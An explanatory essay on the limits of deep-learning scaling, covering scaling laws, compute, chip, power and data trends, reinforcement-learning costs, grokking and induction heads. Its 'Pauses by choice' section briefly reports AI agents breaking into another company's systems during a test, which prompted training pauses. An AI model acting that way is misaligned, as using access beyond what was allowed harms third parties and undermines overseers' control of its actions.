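# Paradigm shifts and hidden phase transitions as routes past the limits of deep-learning scaling

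## What scaling is, and the two routes past its limits

Scaling means improving an artificial intelligence (AI) system by using more computation, more data and a larger model while keeping broadly the same method. It produced most of the past decade's progress in AI. However, each further gain costs more than the last, and researchers disagree about how far scaling can go toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. If further gains become too expensive to justify, progress could still continue in two ways. Researchers could find a different way of building and training systems, which would be a paradigm shift. Or existing methods could cross an unpredicted threshold at which abilities appear abruptly, which would be a phase transition.

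### Loss, compute and the scaling law

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that training sets. A language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, takes in some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable, and repeats the process on more text.

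Loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and researchers average this over many tokens. A loss of 3 corresponds to a probability of roughly one in twenty for the correct token, and a loss of 2 to roughly one in seven. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, about six per parameter per token. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a single pass through 23 billion tokens therefore takes about 2 × 10^20 operations.

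Those two sizes mark the top of the range that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explored. They trained models from 768 parameters upward, most of them transformers, a network design from 2017 in which each token can draw directly on the others in the passage. Loss fell smoothly as models, data and compute grew together, and details such as the network's depth or width hardly mattered. The curve was a power law. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, gives the general form:

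L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute and A is a constant. L∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute because language is partly unpredictable. The loss above the floor is called reducible loss, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

With α = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. Starting from a reducible loss of 1.00, three tenfold increases in compute bring it to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71. The third increase lowers the loss by less than the first and uses a hundred times as much extra compute. Halving the reducible loss takes about a million times the compute.

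The value 0.05 comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who left the floor out of their formula, so strictly their 11 percent applies to the whole loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys other published results and finds exponents between 0.048 and 0.052, also for a formula without a floor. These estimates may all be too low. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the floor can understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. If the true value were 0.10, halving the reducible loss would take about a thousand times the compute, which is still expensive but far less so than at 0.05.

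How bad this is also depends on how much a given reduction in loss improves what a model can do. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points to a graph on which the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold, and calls the returns extremely diminishing. Kaplan and colleagues were more hopeful, and suggested that near the lowest achievable loss, even a small reduction might greatly improve quality. The scaling law cannot settle the question because it relates compute to prediction error, not to what a model with a given error can do.

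Zhao treats scaling laws as empirical regularities, rather than physical laws, that hold while the architecture, data mixture and training procedure stay comparable. Under those conditions they can be very accurate. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on an internal body of code from training runs that used at most 1/10,000 of the compute. Extrapolation is riskier when the recipe changes, as the work of Kaplan and colleagues shows. In their recipe, most new compute went into larger models and the data grew slowly. They calculated that their formulas would contradict one another at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that transformer language models would reach their best performance there. Later work recommended smaller models and much more data for the same compute, and when data grows at that pace, the contradiction occurs at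 a much larger scale.

### Evolutions of the paradigm and true shifts

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, describes the current paradigm as a sequence of steps. In pretraining, a large transformer first learns to predict a huge body of human-generated data. Developers then tune it in several stages, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its parameters are adjusted using a score for the outcome. After that, the parameters stay fixed. When the finished model answers a question, it can spend extra computation on intermediate steps, look things up and use software tools. Over the past year, the later training stages have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more.

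The same authors separate evolutions of this paradigm from true shifts. Their examples of evolutions include near-unlimited context, working memory and continual learning, which is lasting learning from experience after deployment without losing earlier knowledge. Large research communities already pursue these with frontier-scale models. A shift would be more drastic, such as a completely new architecture or optimization procedure. Their candidates include chips that imitate how neurons signal, analog computing, and pretraining by reinforcement learning instead of prediction. They think such shifts are nearly impossible to forecast and will probably come in response to a ceiling on the current approach.

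The distinction is useful, but real cases can be hard to classify. Reasoning models learn, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through long chains of steps before they answer. They keep the transformer and the pretraining, which suggests an addition, and Genewein and colleagues accordingly place reasoning at answer time inside the current paradigm. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe a closely related change, the growing role of learning at inference time (while the model is handling a query), as "another paradigm shift" in the engineering of language models. The two groups disagree about whether the core of the method is the network and its pretraining or when the learning happens. As the use of reinforcement learning grows, it is also hard to say at what share of total compute it changes from a tuning stage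 into the main learning procedure.

Continual learning is even harder to classify. DeepMind's description of the current paradigm includes fixed parameters, so a model whose parameters kept changing in use would depart from it, yet the authors class continual learning as an evolution. Whether that label fits would depend largely on the method. A store of notes that the model consults leaves the core unchanged, whereas a new rule for updating parameters without overwriting old knowledge would replace the learning procedure. The authors' discussion of evolutions even includes Mamba and S4, two architectures that do without the transformer's attention mechanism.

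By a stricter test, a change is a paradigm shift if it replaces the core architecture or learning procedure, and an evolution if it adds to them. Reasoning training is then an evolution, and continual learning could turn out to be either. If reasoning training is instead counted as a shift, one can argue that shifts arrive every few years and that existing trend lines already include them. Otherwise, the last shift may have been the transformer.

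### Phase transitions, and two ways for them to be hidden

Water cooled gradually from 20°C to 1°C stays much the same liquid, but a little more cooling abruptly changes its structure and turns it into a solid. Physicists explain this with free energy, a quantity that matter held at a given temperature and pressure tends to minimize. The free energies of liquid water and ice both vary smoothly with temperature, but they cross at 0°C, and below that point ice has the lower value. Zhao applies this picture to neural networks as an abstract model. One low point of a landscape represents a network that has memorized its training examples, and another represents a network that has found the general rule. In the model, training deforms the landscape smoothly until, at some moment, the second low point becomes the deeper one.

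In AI systems, the gradual cause can be training time or model scale, and each requires different evidence. Researchers look for transitions over training time by following one network through training. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network masters a task long after memorizing its training examples. For transitions over scale, they compare separately trained models of different sizes and look for emergent abilities, which are absent in the smaller models but present in the larger ones. Each data point requires a full training run, so there are few of them, and researchers dispute whether the apparent jumps are real.

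A threshold in training time can also look like a threshold in model size. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given level of performance in fewer training steps, so if every model in a comparison stops after the same number of steps, the larger ones may be the only ones that have reached the threshold.

A transition can be "hidden" in two senses. One is that it has already happened but an average conceals it. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that networks acquire knowledge in discrete chunks, the most frequently used first. If the frequency of the k-th chunk is proportional to k^(−(1+a)), with a > 0, then once the network has learned the first n chunks, the frequencies of the rest add up to roughly a constant times n^(−a), which is also a power law. The total loss therefore follows a smooth curve even though every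 individual gain is a jump.

A single jump in ability can barely change the average loss. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and acquiring it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The average loss then falls by 0.0004, which is too small to notice in a total of 2 or 3. The evidence that real language models work this way is suggestive so far. Michaud and colleagues confirmed their prediction on toy datasets, but for language models they found only tentatively that skill frequencies follow a suitable power law. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites more direct evidence from Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split the loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the mean had obscured.

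The other meaning concerns a transition that no model has yet reached. In Zhao's schematic account, an ideal model, infinitely large and perfectly trained, has some ability with a margin to spare. A real model falls short of the ideal because its size and data are limited and its training is imperfect. It shows the ability only when these shortfalls together are smaller than the margin. The shortfalls could therefore shrink steadily for years with no sign of the ability before it appeared.

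Researchers can look for hidden transitions in existing models by breaking the average into its parts. They have no comparable test for future transitions, because the absence of an ability from every model so far is consistent with both a threshold just ahead and no threshold at all.

### What observers could see in advance

The people working on a new method would be the first to notice signs of a paradigm shift, and even they might misjudge it. Suppose that at a small compute budget a new method leaves 10 percent more reducible loss than the established one, but its scaling exponent is 0.07 instead of 0.05. It looks worse in small tests and overtakes the established method only after compute has grown about 120-fold. Genewein and colleagues point out that researchers may recognize a shift only at sufficient scale, and that reaching that scale takes heavy investment and engineering, possibly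 on hardware and software poorly suited to the method.

This probably helps the owners of the most compute, who can test other people's ideas at full scale. Their lead would be less secure if the new method needed far less compute or data, and even less secure if it ran on a different kind of chip. The shift would be hard to predict from existing trend lines, because they describe a different family of models. A slowdown on the old curve might lead more researchers to look for an alternative, but it wouldn't be evidence that one exists.

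A phase transition over scale favours incumbents more than a paradigm shift does, since whoever trains the largest model is likely to cross the threshold first. How long that lead lasts depends partly on the growth of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows about tenfold a year, the product of improvements in hardware (1.5 times a year), growth in spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times), and they stress that each factor is uncertain. At that pace, a rival with a tenth of the leader's effective compute would reach the same threshold about a year later. A transition that depended on a particular kind of data, or on unusually long training, might not favour the largest developer at all.

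The average loss could stay smooth through such a transition. Measurements inside the network might give earlier warning. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually build up "quiet" internal features before they suddenly master a task. Looking for such features requires access to the model at intermediate stages of training, which in practice only the developer and those it cooperates with have. If the threshold lies beyond the largest existing model, the developer has only theory and small-scale analogies to go on, and may not learn of the ability until training has finished.

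### A jump in level and a change in rate

Either route could raise capabilities once or make them grow faster from then on. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and someone discovers a way to make training 100 times as efficient. The field jumps two years ahead of its old trend and, if nothing else changes, is still two years ahead a decade later. The size of a discontinuity like this is usually measured in years of progress at the previous rate.

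Now suppose instead that the annual growth factor doubles, from 10 to 20. After one year the field is ahead of the old trend by only a factor of two, which could easily fall within the uncertainty of such estimates. After seven years it is ahead by a factor of 128, more than the one-off discovery delivered.

Each case corresponds to a change in the scaling law. A method that lowers the constant A without changing the exponent has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor at every scale, whereas the benefit of a higher exponent grows with compute. A paradigm shift could do either. A phase transition would ordinarily raise the level of one ability or a group of abilities without changing the pace of later progress. The exception is an ability that is useful for AI research. Genewein and colleagues discuss the feedback that could follow, in which better systems speed up work on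 their successors. A jump in level could then lead to a change in rate.

A single model well above the trend line fits both explanations. To tell them apart, we need to see whether later models follow a line parallel to the old one or keep moving further away from it.

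## Measurements of whether scaling is slowing

"Scaling is slowing" can mean three things. Compute, data, power and money may be growing more slowly than before. Each unit of these inputs may produce less improvement. Or some abilities may never appear, however much of these inputs developers add. People often conflate these claims, although any one of them could be true while the others are false.

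### What would count as evidence

Slower growth in inputs is the easiest kind of slowdown to check. It would show up as a falling growth rate in training compute, chip sales or spending.

Falling returns are harder to establish, because the scaling law already predicts a smaller absolute gain from each tenfold increase in compute. If a large run's loss lay above the curve fitted to smaller runs with the same recipe, that would be evidence that returns had worsened. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, points out that a shortage of compute, or even data, would stop developers from exploiting a scaling law but wouldn't disprove it. Loss could also keep falling as predicted while each reduction improved useful abilities less.

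To show that an ability will never arrive, researchers would need scores that stay flat over many orders of magnitude of compute, and a reason to expect them to stay flat. Bouchard's essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) mixes all three claims. Bouchard cites limits on electricity and data, the poor scaling of reinforcement learning, and weak generalization, and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000. Bouchard's evidence included the claim that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific field. A year later, that claim is hard to maintain. Genewein and colleagues list AI-generated work that includes a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and faster algorithms for multiplying matrices.

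### Compute, chips and money

Published data on training compute show no slowdown. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6, while the cost of training has risen by a factor of 3.5 a year. It lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. These data could easily miss a recent change, because information on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025, according to a footnote in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

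Chip sales are more current and do show a slowdown. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of further deceleration, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Computing power may also understate what the new chips can do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a measure that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year on that measure, while compute grew 2.6 times.

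The leading laboratories have outpaced the industry by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled each year, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together held 15 to 20 percent of the operational stock at the end of 2025. If two companies start with 20 percent and these growth rates continue, their share reaches 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five. The leading laboratories can therefore keep outgrowing the industry only until around 2030, or for less time if several others are expanding as quickly.

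After that, fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's author thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Money is already getting tighter. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The compute estimates' author still expects no "wall" in 2029, because even flat spending would add chips for years and the chips would keep improving.

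Training runs have also been getting longer, but this source of growth could end earlier. Epoch AI finds that training time at the frontier has grown 1.4 times a year and will reach its useful limit, about nine months, around 2027 (90 percent interval: 2025 to 2029). The limit exists because a run keeps the algorithms and chips it started with while newer ones improve. Suppose a run must finish on a fixed date and lasts d years, while algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate g. Its effective compute is proportional to d × e^(−gd), which is highest when d = 1/g. With algorithms improving 3 times a year and chips 1.35 times, g is about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips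 at once.

### Power and the chip supply chain

Power looks less likely to limit scaling this decade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and notes that the United States is building power infrastructure to meet the demand and to link data centres in different regions. Without such links, the size of a single site matters more. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site overtakes Hyperion, these figures suggest that growth will slow to a doubling every eleven months or slightly less.

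The safety report also judges that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from scaling at current rates before 2030, provided investment holds up. The scarcest inputs so far have been high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor in one unit. Year-end figures collected by Epoch AI imply that packaging capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, grew about 2.6 times in 2024 and 1.9 times in 2025. Processor wafers were easier to get because AI chips used only about 11 percent of the most advanced capacity and their designers could outbid other customers. In *Introducing the AI chip components explorer*, Epoch AI expects wafer supply to become a more serious bottleneck within a few years. An analyst interviewed in Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* expects memory shortages to constrain the industry for the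 rest of the decade.

Bigger investments also take longer to deliver. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates about half a year to buy up to $1 billion of processors, but two to three years to build a data centre or power plant costing $10 billion to $30 billion. A company that must commit money three years ahead has fewer chances to increase its investment after each success. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, projects that the current trend will continue to 2030, when the largest models would use 1,000 times the compute of those of 2025 and need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. The two forecasts disagree mostly about whether anyone will fund this growth.

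### Human-written text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known forecast of a data shortage. It estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens, and expected language models to use all of it between 2026, the current year, and 2032. Epoch AI, which published the work, gave a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens for the stock.

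More recent estimates are informal and tend to give the limit in terms of compute. A commenter in the online discussion *How well does RL scale* expects natural text to run out for training runs of about 10^27 to 10^28 operations. Growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest runs would pass through that range between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2027, or about five months later if only half the compute goes into pretraining. Similarly, according to the comment on scaling laws quoted earlier, some trouble is plausible with the compute of 2026, and a lot of trouble is likely by 2028–2030. *AI in 2030* gives a more optimistic forecast, in which synthetic data and other media, such as images and video, fill the gap.

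*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites figures from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, according to which the web grows roughly linearly, while training compute grows exponentially. Developers will therefore have more and more compute for each new token, and several research groups have tested how much the extra compute helps.

With ordinary methods, extra compute helps little when the amount of data is fixed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) fixed the data at 200 million tokens and placed no limit on compute. Repeating the data lowered the loss at first, but too many repetitions made the model overfit, meaning it learned the particular examples at the expense of general patterns. Using ten times as many parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

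Rewriting the data helps more than repeating it. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) trained two models with 8 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens each, all derived from the same 10 billion tokens of original documents. One model was trained on the documents four times, while the other was trained on them once, with added text that reasoned through their content. The first model's scores levelled off or rose slowly once it ran out of new text, but the second model's kept improving, particularly in mathematics. If a stronger model writes the added reasoning, some of this gain comes from that model's knowledge. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also trains the text generator itself to keep extracting useful material from the same documents. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that repetition and paraphrase lower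 the loss without new data, but with diminishing returns.

These experiments are tiny by frontier standards, so they shouldn't be used to predict when scaling will slow. They do show how a shortage of one input lowers the return on another. A developer with plenty of chips but no new text would get less improvement from each extra unit of compute, even though the law relating loss to compute and data together still held.

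### The "wall" reports of late 2024

In November 2024, two news reports suggested that the gains from scaling were already shrinking. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on its predecessor by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Its sources were OpenAI employees who had used or tested Orion, one of whom said it might be no better than earlier models at coding. Employees and researchers blamed a shortage of high-quality data, and said that synthetic data was making the new model resemble older ones. Reuters then reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, said the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Three unnamed sources told Reuters of delays and disappointing results at several laboratories.

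This was testimony about quality, with no published curve of loss against compute. Sutskever's new company stood to gain from the idea that scale mattered less, because it had much less money than its rivals. Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5, also seems to have had a smaller increase in compute than earlier generations. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times the pretraining compute of its predecessor. *Slowdown After 2028* puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations and GPT-4.5 at perhaps 3 × 10^26, a factor of 15, or about 60 percent of a full GPT step on a logarithmic scale. This smaller increase would be expected to produce a smaller improvement, but without the loss figures nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the improvement was even smaller than the added compute would predict.

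The laboratories shifted their focus from scaling pretraining to scaling reinforcement learning. OpenAI had launched its first reasoning model, o1, two months before the reports appeared. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describing reinforcement learning on chains of thought as the new focus of scaling in 2024. According to outside estimates, GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less total training compute than GPT-4.5. This was probably because reinforcement learning on a smaller model offered more improvement per dollar than another round of pretraining. Capabilities kept rising through 2026. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the best models' scores on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks have risen faster than those of non-reasoning models.

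The reports were therefore right that pretraining alone had become a poor investment by then, but wrong if read as a forecast that progress would stall. GPT-5 also makes training compute a less reliable measure of progress, because it shows that a flagship model can be trained with less compute than an earlier one and still be better.

### What more reinforcement learning would cost

Reinforcement learning could also hit a limit. In the November 2025 preprint *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord worked out how much compute further scaling would take, mostly from OpenAI's published charts.

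1. OpenAI launched o1 with two charts of its scores on a mathematics competition, each covering about a hundredfold range of compute. A hundred times more inference compute, spent while answering, raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent. A hundred times more reinforcement-learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. Ord reads the second slope as half the first, so that going from 20 to 80 percent through training takes 10,000 times the compute. (Taken literally, those end points give about 4,000.) A later chart for o3, the next model, roughly agrees: 26 to 88 percent over a factor of 10,000.

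2. Two earlier studies suggest that 100 times more training compute, the size of one GPT step, is worth about 1,000 times more inference. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as inference, a GPT step takes 1,000,000 times more of it.

3. At first this was cheap. Call the pretraining compute 1 and suppose that reinforcement learning grew from 0.01 to 0.1 between o1 and o3. The total then rose only from 1.01 to 1.1. But a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, ten times more reinforcement learning takes the total from 2 to 11, a factor of 5.5. A million times more multiplies it by about 500,000, which Ord rounds to a million.

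4. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 processors. A millionfold increase would mean replacing each processor with five data centres of the same size, and using five years of the world's electricity production.

Ord concluded that reinforcement learning could grow another 10 or 100 times, enough for "another jump or two" beyond GPT-5, before cheap scaling ended. A month earlier, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* had allowed only the factor of 10. After that, developers can scale only inference, which they must pay for again every time someone uses the model. Bouchard cites the same calculation but calls the resulting gain modest, whereas Ord equates it with a full step between GPT generations.

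The result depends heavily on the slope, and Ord had little data for measuring it. His training curves come from one company and one kind of mathematics test, on charts without absolute compute figures, and he extends them far beyond their range. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that better algorithms can make the slope steeper, and cites a much smaller-scale experiment in which one method had more than twice the slope of another. OpenAI also had little reason to economize on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the total cost. If the slope doubled, Ord's factor of 1,000,000 would shrink to 1,000. Starting from a model like Grok 4, total training compute would then have to rise about 500-fold, which would be very expensive but not absurd, and would take roughly four years if compute grew fivefold each year.

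In the discussion thread, a commenter whom Ord addresses as Jacob reached a similar range by different reasoning, guessing that a GPT step would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord had linked the poor scaling to how little information reinforcement learning extracts from each unit of compute. Jacob replied that a constant inefficiency shifts the curve without making it flatter. Ord conceded this and suggested a partial explanation for the flatness. In one published training run, the model's answers grew by about one token per training step. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If that is the main cause, keeping answers shorter during training might improve the slope.

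Another commenter argued that reinforcement learning raises the maximum performance that extra inference can achieve, so a purely pretrained Grok 4 given 100 times longer to think would not match the finished model. Ord agreed that the training makes longer reasoning possible, and said this was why the cost per use would keep growing. Epoch AI thinks the higher cost is temporary. It roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, though benchmarks may overstate the capability of the small, cheap models behind part of that decline.

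The gains of 2026 do not settle the dispute, because Ord had allowed for another jump or two. A better test would be a newer model's published training curve spanning several powers of ten in reinforcement-learning compute.

### Pauses by choice

Some training stopped in 2026 for reasons unrelated to these limits. In August, after its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run until August 28. In September it said it would pause training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic also reported suspending its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

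A pause can look like a technical slowdown in the data because it delays releases and leaves a gap in the record of training compute. But the chips and the method are still available after a pause, so the loss should fall along the old curve when training resumes, which it would not do after a technical slowdown. Anyone who fits a trend to models released in late 2026 and 2027 will need to know which runs developers held back.

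### Which claims the measurements support

The evidence for a slowdown is strongest for inputs, though so far it comes mainly from chip supply rather than from the laboratories. Growth in new chip capacity has fallen by more than half since 2023, and the leading developers have compensated by taking a larger share of that capacity, which they cannot do indefinitely. Growth in frontier training compute seems likely to slow between about 2027 and 2030 unless AI revenue grows enough to pay for the current pace, but nobody has yet measured such a slowdown.

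The evidence for diminishing returns is narrower. Training on repeated text improves a model less than training on new text, and reinforcement learning probably scaled worse than pretraining in the two OpenAI models for which outsiders have scaling curves. No published measurement shows a frontier model with a higher loss than its scaling law predicted, but developers release too little data for outsiders to rule this out.

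Measuring inputs cannot show that an ability will never arrive. A long slowdown in compute growth would make it harder to find out whether the ability will arrive, because reaching a threshold at ten times the compute of the largest model would take several years, rather than less than two at the recent pace.

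## Training experiments: sudden learning beneath a smooth loss curve

Researchers look for sudden gains in ability that the average loss may hide by saving copies of a network at regular intervals during training and testing each copy for a particular skill. They have found abrupt learning in arithmetic, grammar and the use of context. In several cases, the parts of the network responsible for an ability began to form well before it appeared. How much this matters for the largest models depends on how large the gains are and whether anyone could predict them.

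### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table was division modulo 97, where whole numbers wrap round after 96, as hours do on a clock. The researchers trained the network on half of the table and tested it on the other half. The network received every number as an unrelated symbol, so it could learn how the numbers behave only from the training half.

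Within 1,000 training steps, the network answered nearly all the training examples correctly. On the other half of the table, it showed very little sign of having learned the rule until about 100,000 steps, and it approached perfect accuracy only after almost 1,000,000. Grokking here came long after the network had learned the training examples, and although it looks sudden on a logarithmic time axis, the improvement took up most of the run.

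The delay depended on how much data the network had. With plenty of examples, accuracy on the training and test data rose more or less together. On a table of permutations, when the amount of data was near the minimum, removing 1 percent of it lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent. Power and colleagues pointed out that this trades compute for data and suggested checking whether it works on other datasets, which matters to developers who are running short of text. But long training doesn't guarantee a jump. On the table for x³ + xy² + y, the network memorized its examples but didn't generalize within the time allowed, even when it saw 95 percent of the entries.

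### Progress inside the network before the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the long plateau. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It quickly memorized these examples, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

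The researchers then took the finished network apart and found that it adds numbers by rotating around a circle:

1. It represents each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle w × a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It combines the points for a and b, using standard trigonometric identities, to get the angle w × (a + b).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

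With a single circle, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, barely below the correct answer's 1. The network used five circles, each with a different frequency k. Their cosines all peak at the correct answer and tend to cancel elsewhere. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously worsened the network's performance, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 percent.

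Once they knew the mechanism, the researchers could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They used two progress measures, which are quantities that change steadily before a visible jump. "Restricted loss" is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the output, so it falls as the general method improves. "Excluded loss" is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed from the output, so it rises as the network relies less on memorization.

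For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the circuit for addition (the components that carry it out) was forming. The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall during this period, but the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped suddenly only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the network lost its memorized answers.

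Nanda and colleagues attribute this last stage to weight decay, a part of the training procedure that constantly shrinks the parameters. The addition circuit solves the task with smaller parameters than memorization needs, so weight decay favours it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, notes that researchers used this account of competing circuits to predict two related behaviours, which experiments confirmed. However, weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Nanda's networks never grokked without it or a similar technique, but the million-step division run used no weight decay.

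Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) give a more general account in *Omnigrok*. They plotted loss against the overall size of the parameters. The training loss is low for any sufficiently large size, whereas the test loss is lowest at an intermediate size. A network whose parameters start out too large can therefore fit its examples quickly but generalize only after the parameters have shrunk. Liu and colleagues used this finding to produce grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in arithmetic. The delay therefore depends heavily on the training setup and is not a fixed property of the task.

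The idea of a progress measure came from Barak, Edelman and colleagues, who studied parity problems in 2022. The parity of a set of bits is whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. In a sparse parity problem, only a few of the bits matter, and the network has to learn which. A guess based on all but one of the relevant bits is right only half the time, so accuracy can stay at chance until the network has found nearly everything it needs. According to Nanda and colleagues, Barak's group proved that training would amplify a certain mechanism and defined a measure to track it.

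Nanda and colleagues could calculate the restricted loss only after training, because it depends on the five frequencies, which they got from the finished network. These measures are also specific to one small task and took a lot of manual work to derive. The researchers say they cannot predict when the jump will come.

### Induction heads

Some transitions are large enough to show in the average loss. The clearest example involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it uses. If a text contains the sequence A B C and later repeats A B, a type of attention head called an induction head finds the token that followed B the first time and predicts C again. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that attaches to each token a record of the one before it, so an ordinary transformer with only one layer can't form this circuit.

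Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked how these heads formed during training. According to Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, they analysed 34 transformers, and every one with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. To see how well a model used earlier text, they measured how much lower its loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 before the change and about 0.4 afterwards. Since loss is a logarithm, this means that the additional context multiplied the probability of the correct token by less than 1.2 before the change and by about 1.5 afterwards.

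The change appears as a small bump in the loss curve, the only point in training where the decline doesn't steadily slow. Olsson and colleagues infer that the change must affect a large share of the model's predictions, because the curve averages over many thousands of tokens. They add that the emergence of many behaviours people find interesting, such as arithmetic, would be microscopic on the same curve.

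The timing could have been a coincidence, so the researchers also changed the architecture. They built the earlier head's contribution into the attention calculation, which let an induction circuit form within a single layer. Barez and colleagues report that one-layer models then learned to use context as they otherwise never did, and that the transition came earlier in deeper models. These results are good evidence that the circuit caused the improvement.

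*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a similar jump in a more controlled task, in which a small transformer had to copy the correct label from examples in its context. Each context contained only two of the five labels. The network first learned to guess at random between those two. Then the loss suddenly fell to almost zero and accuracy rose to 99.99 percent, just as induction heads formed in the second layer.

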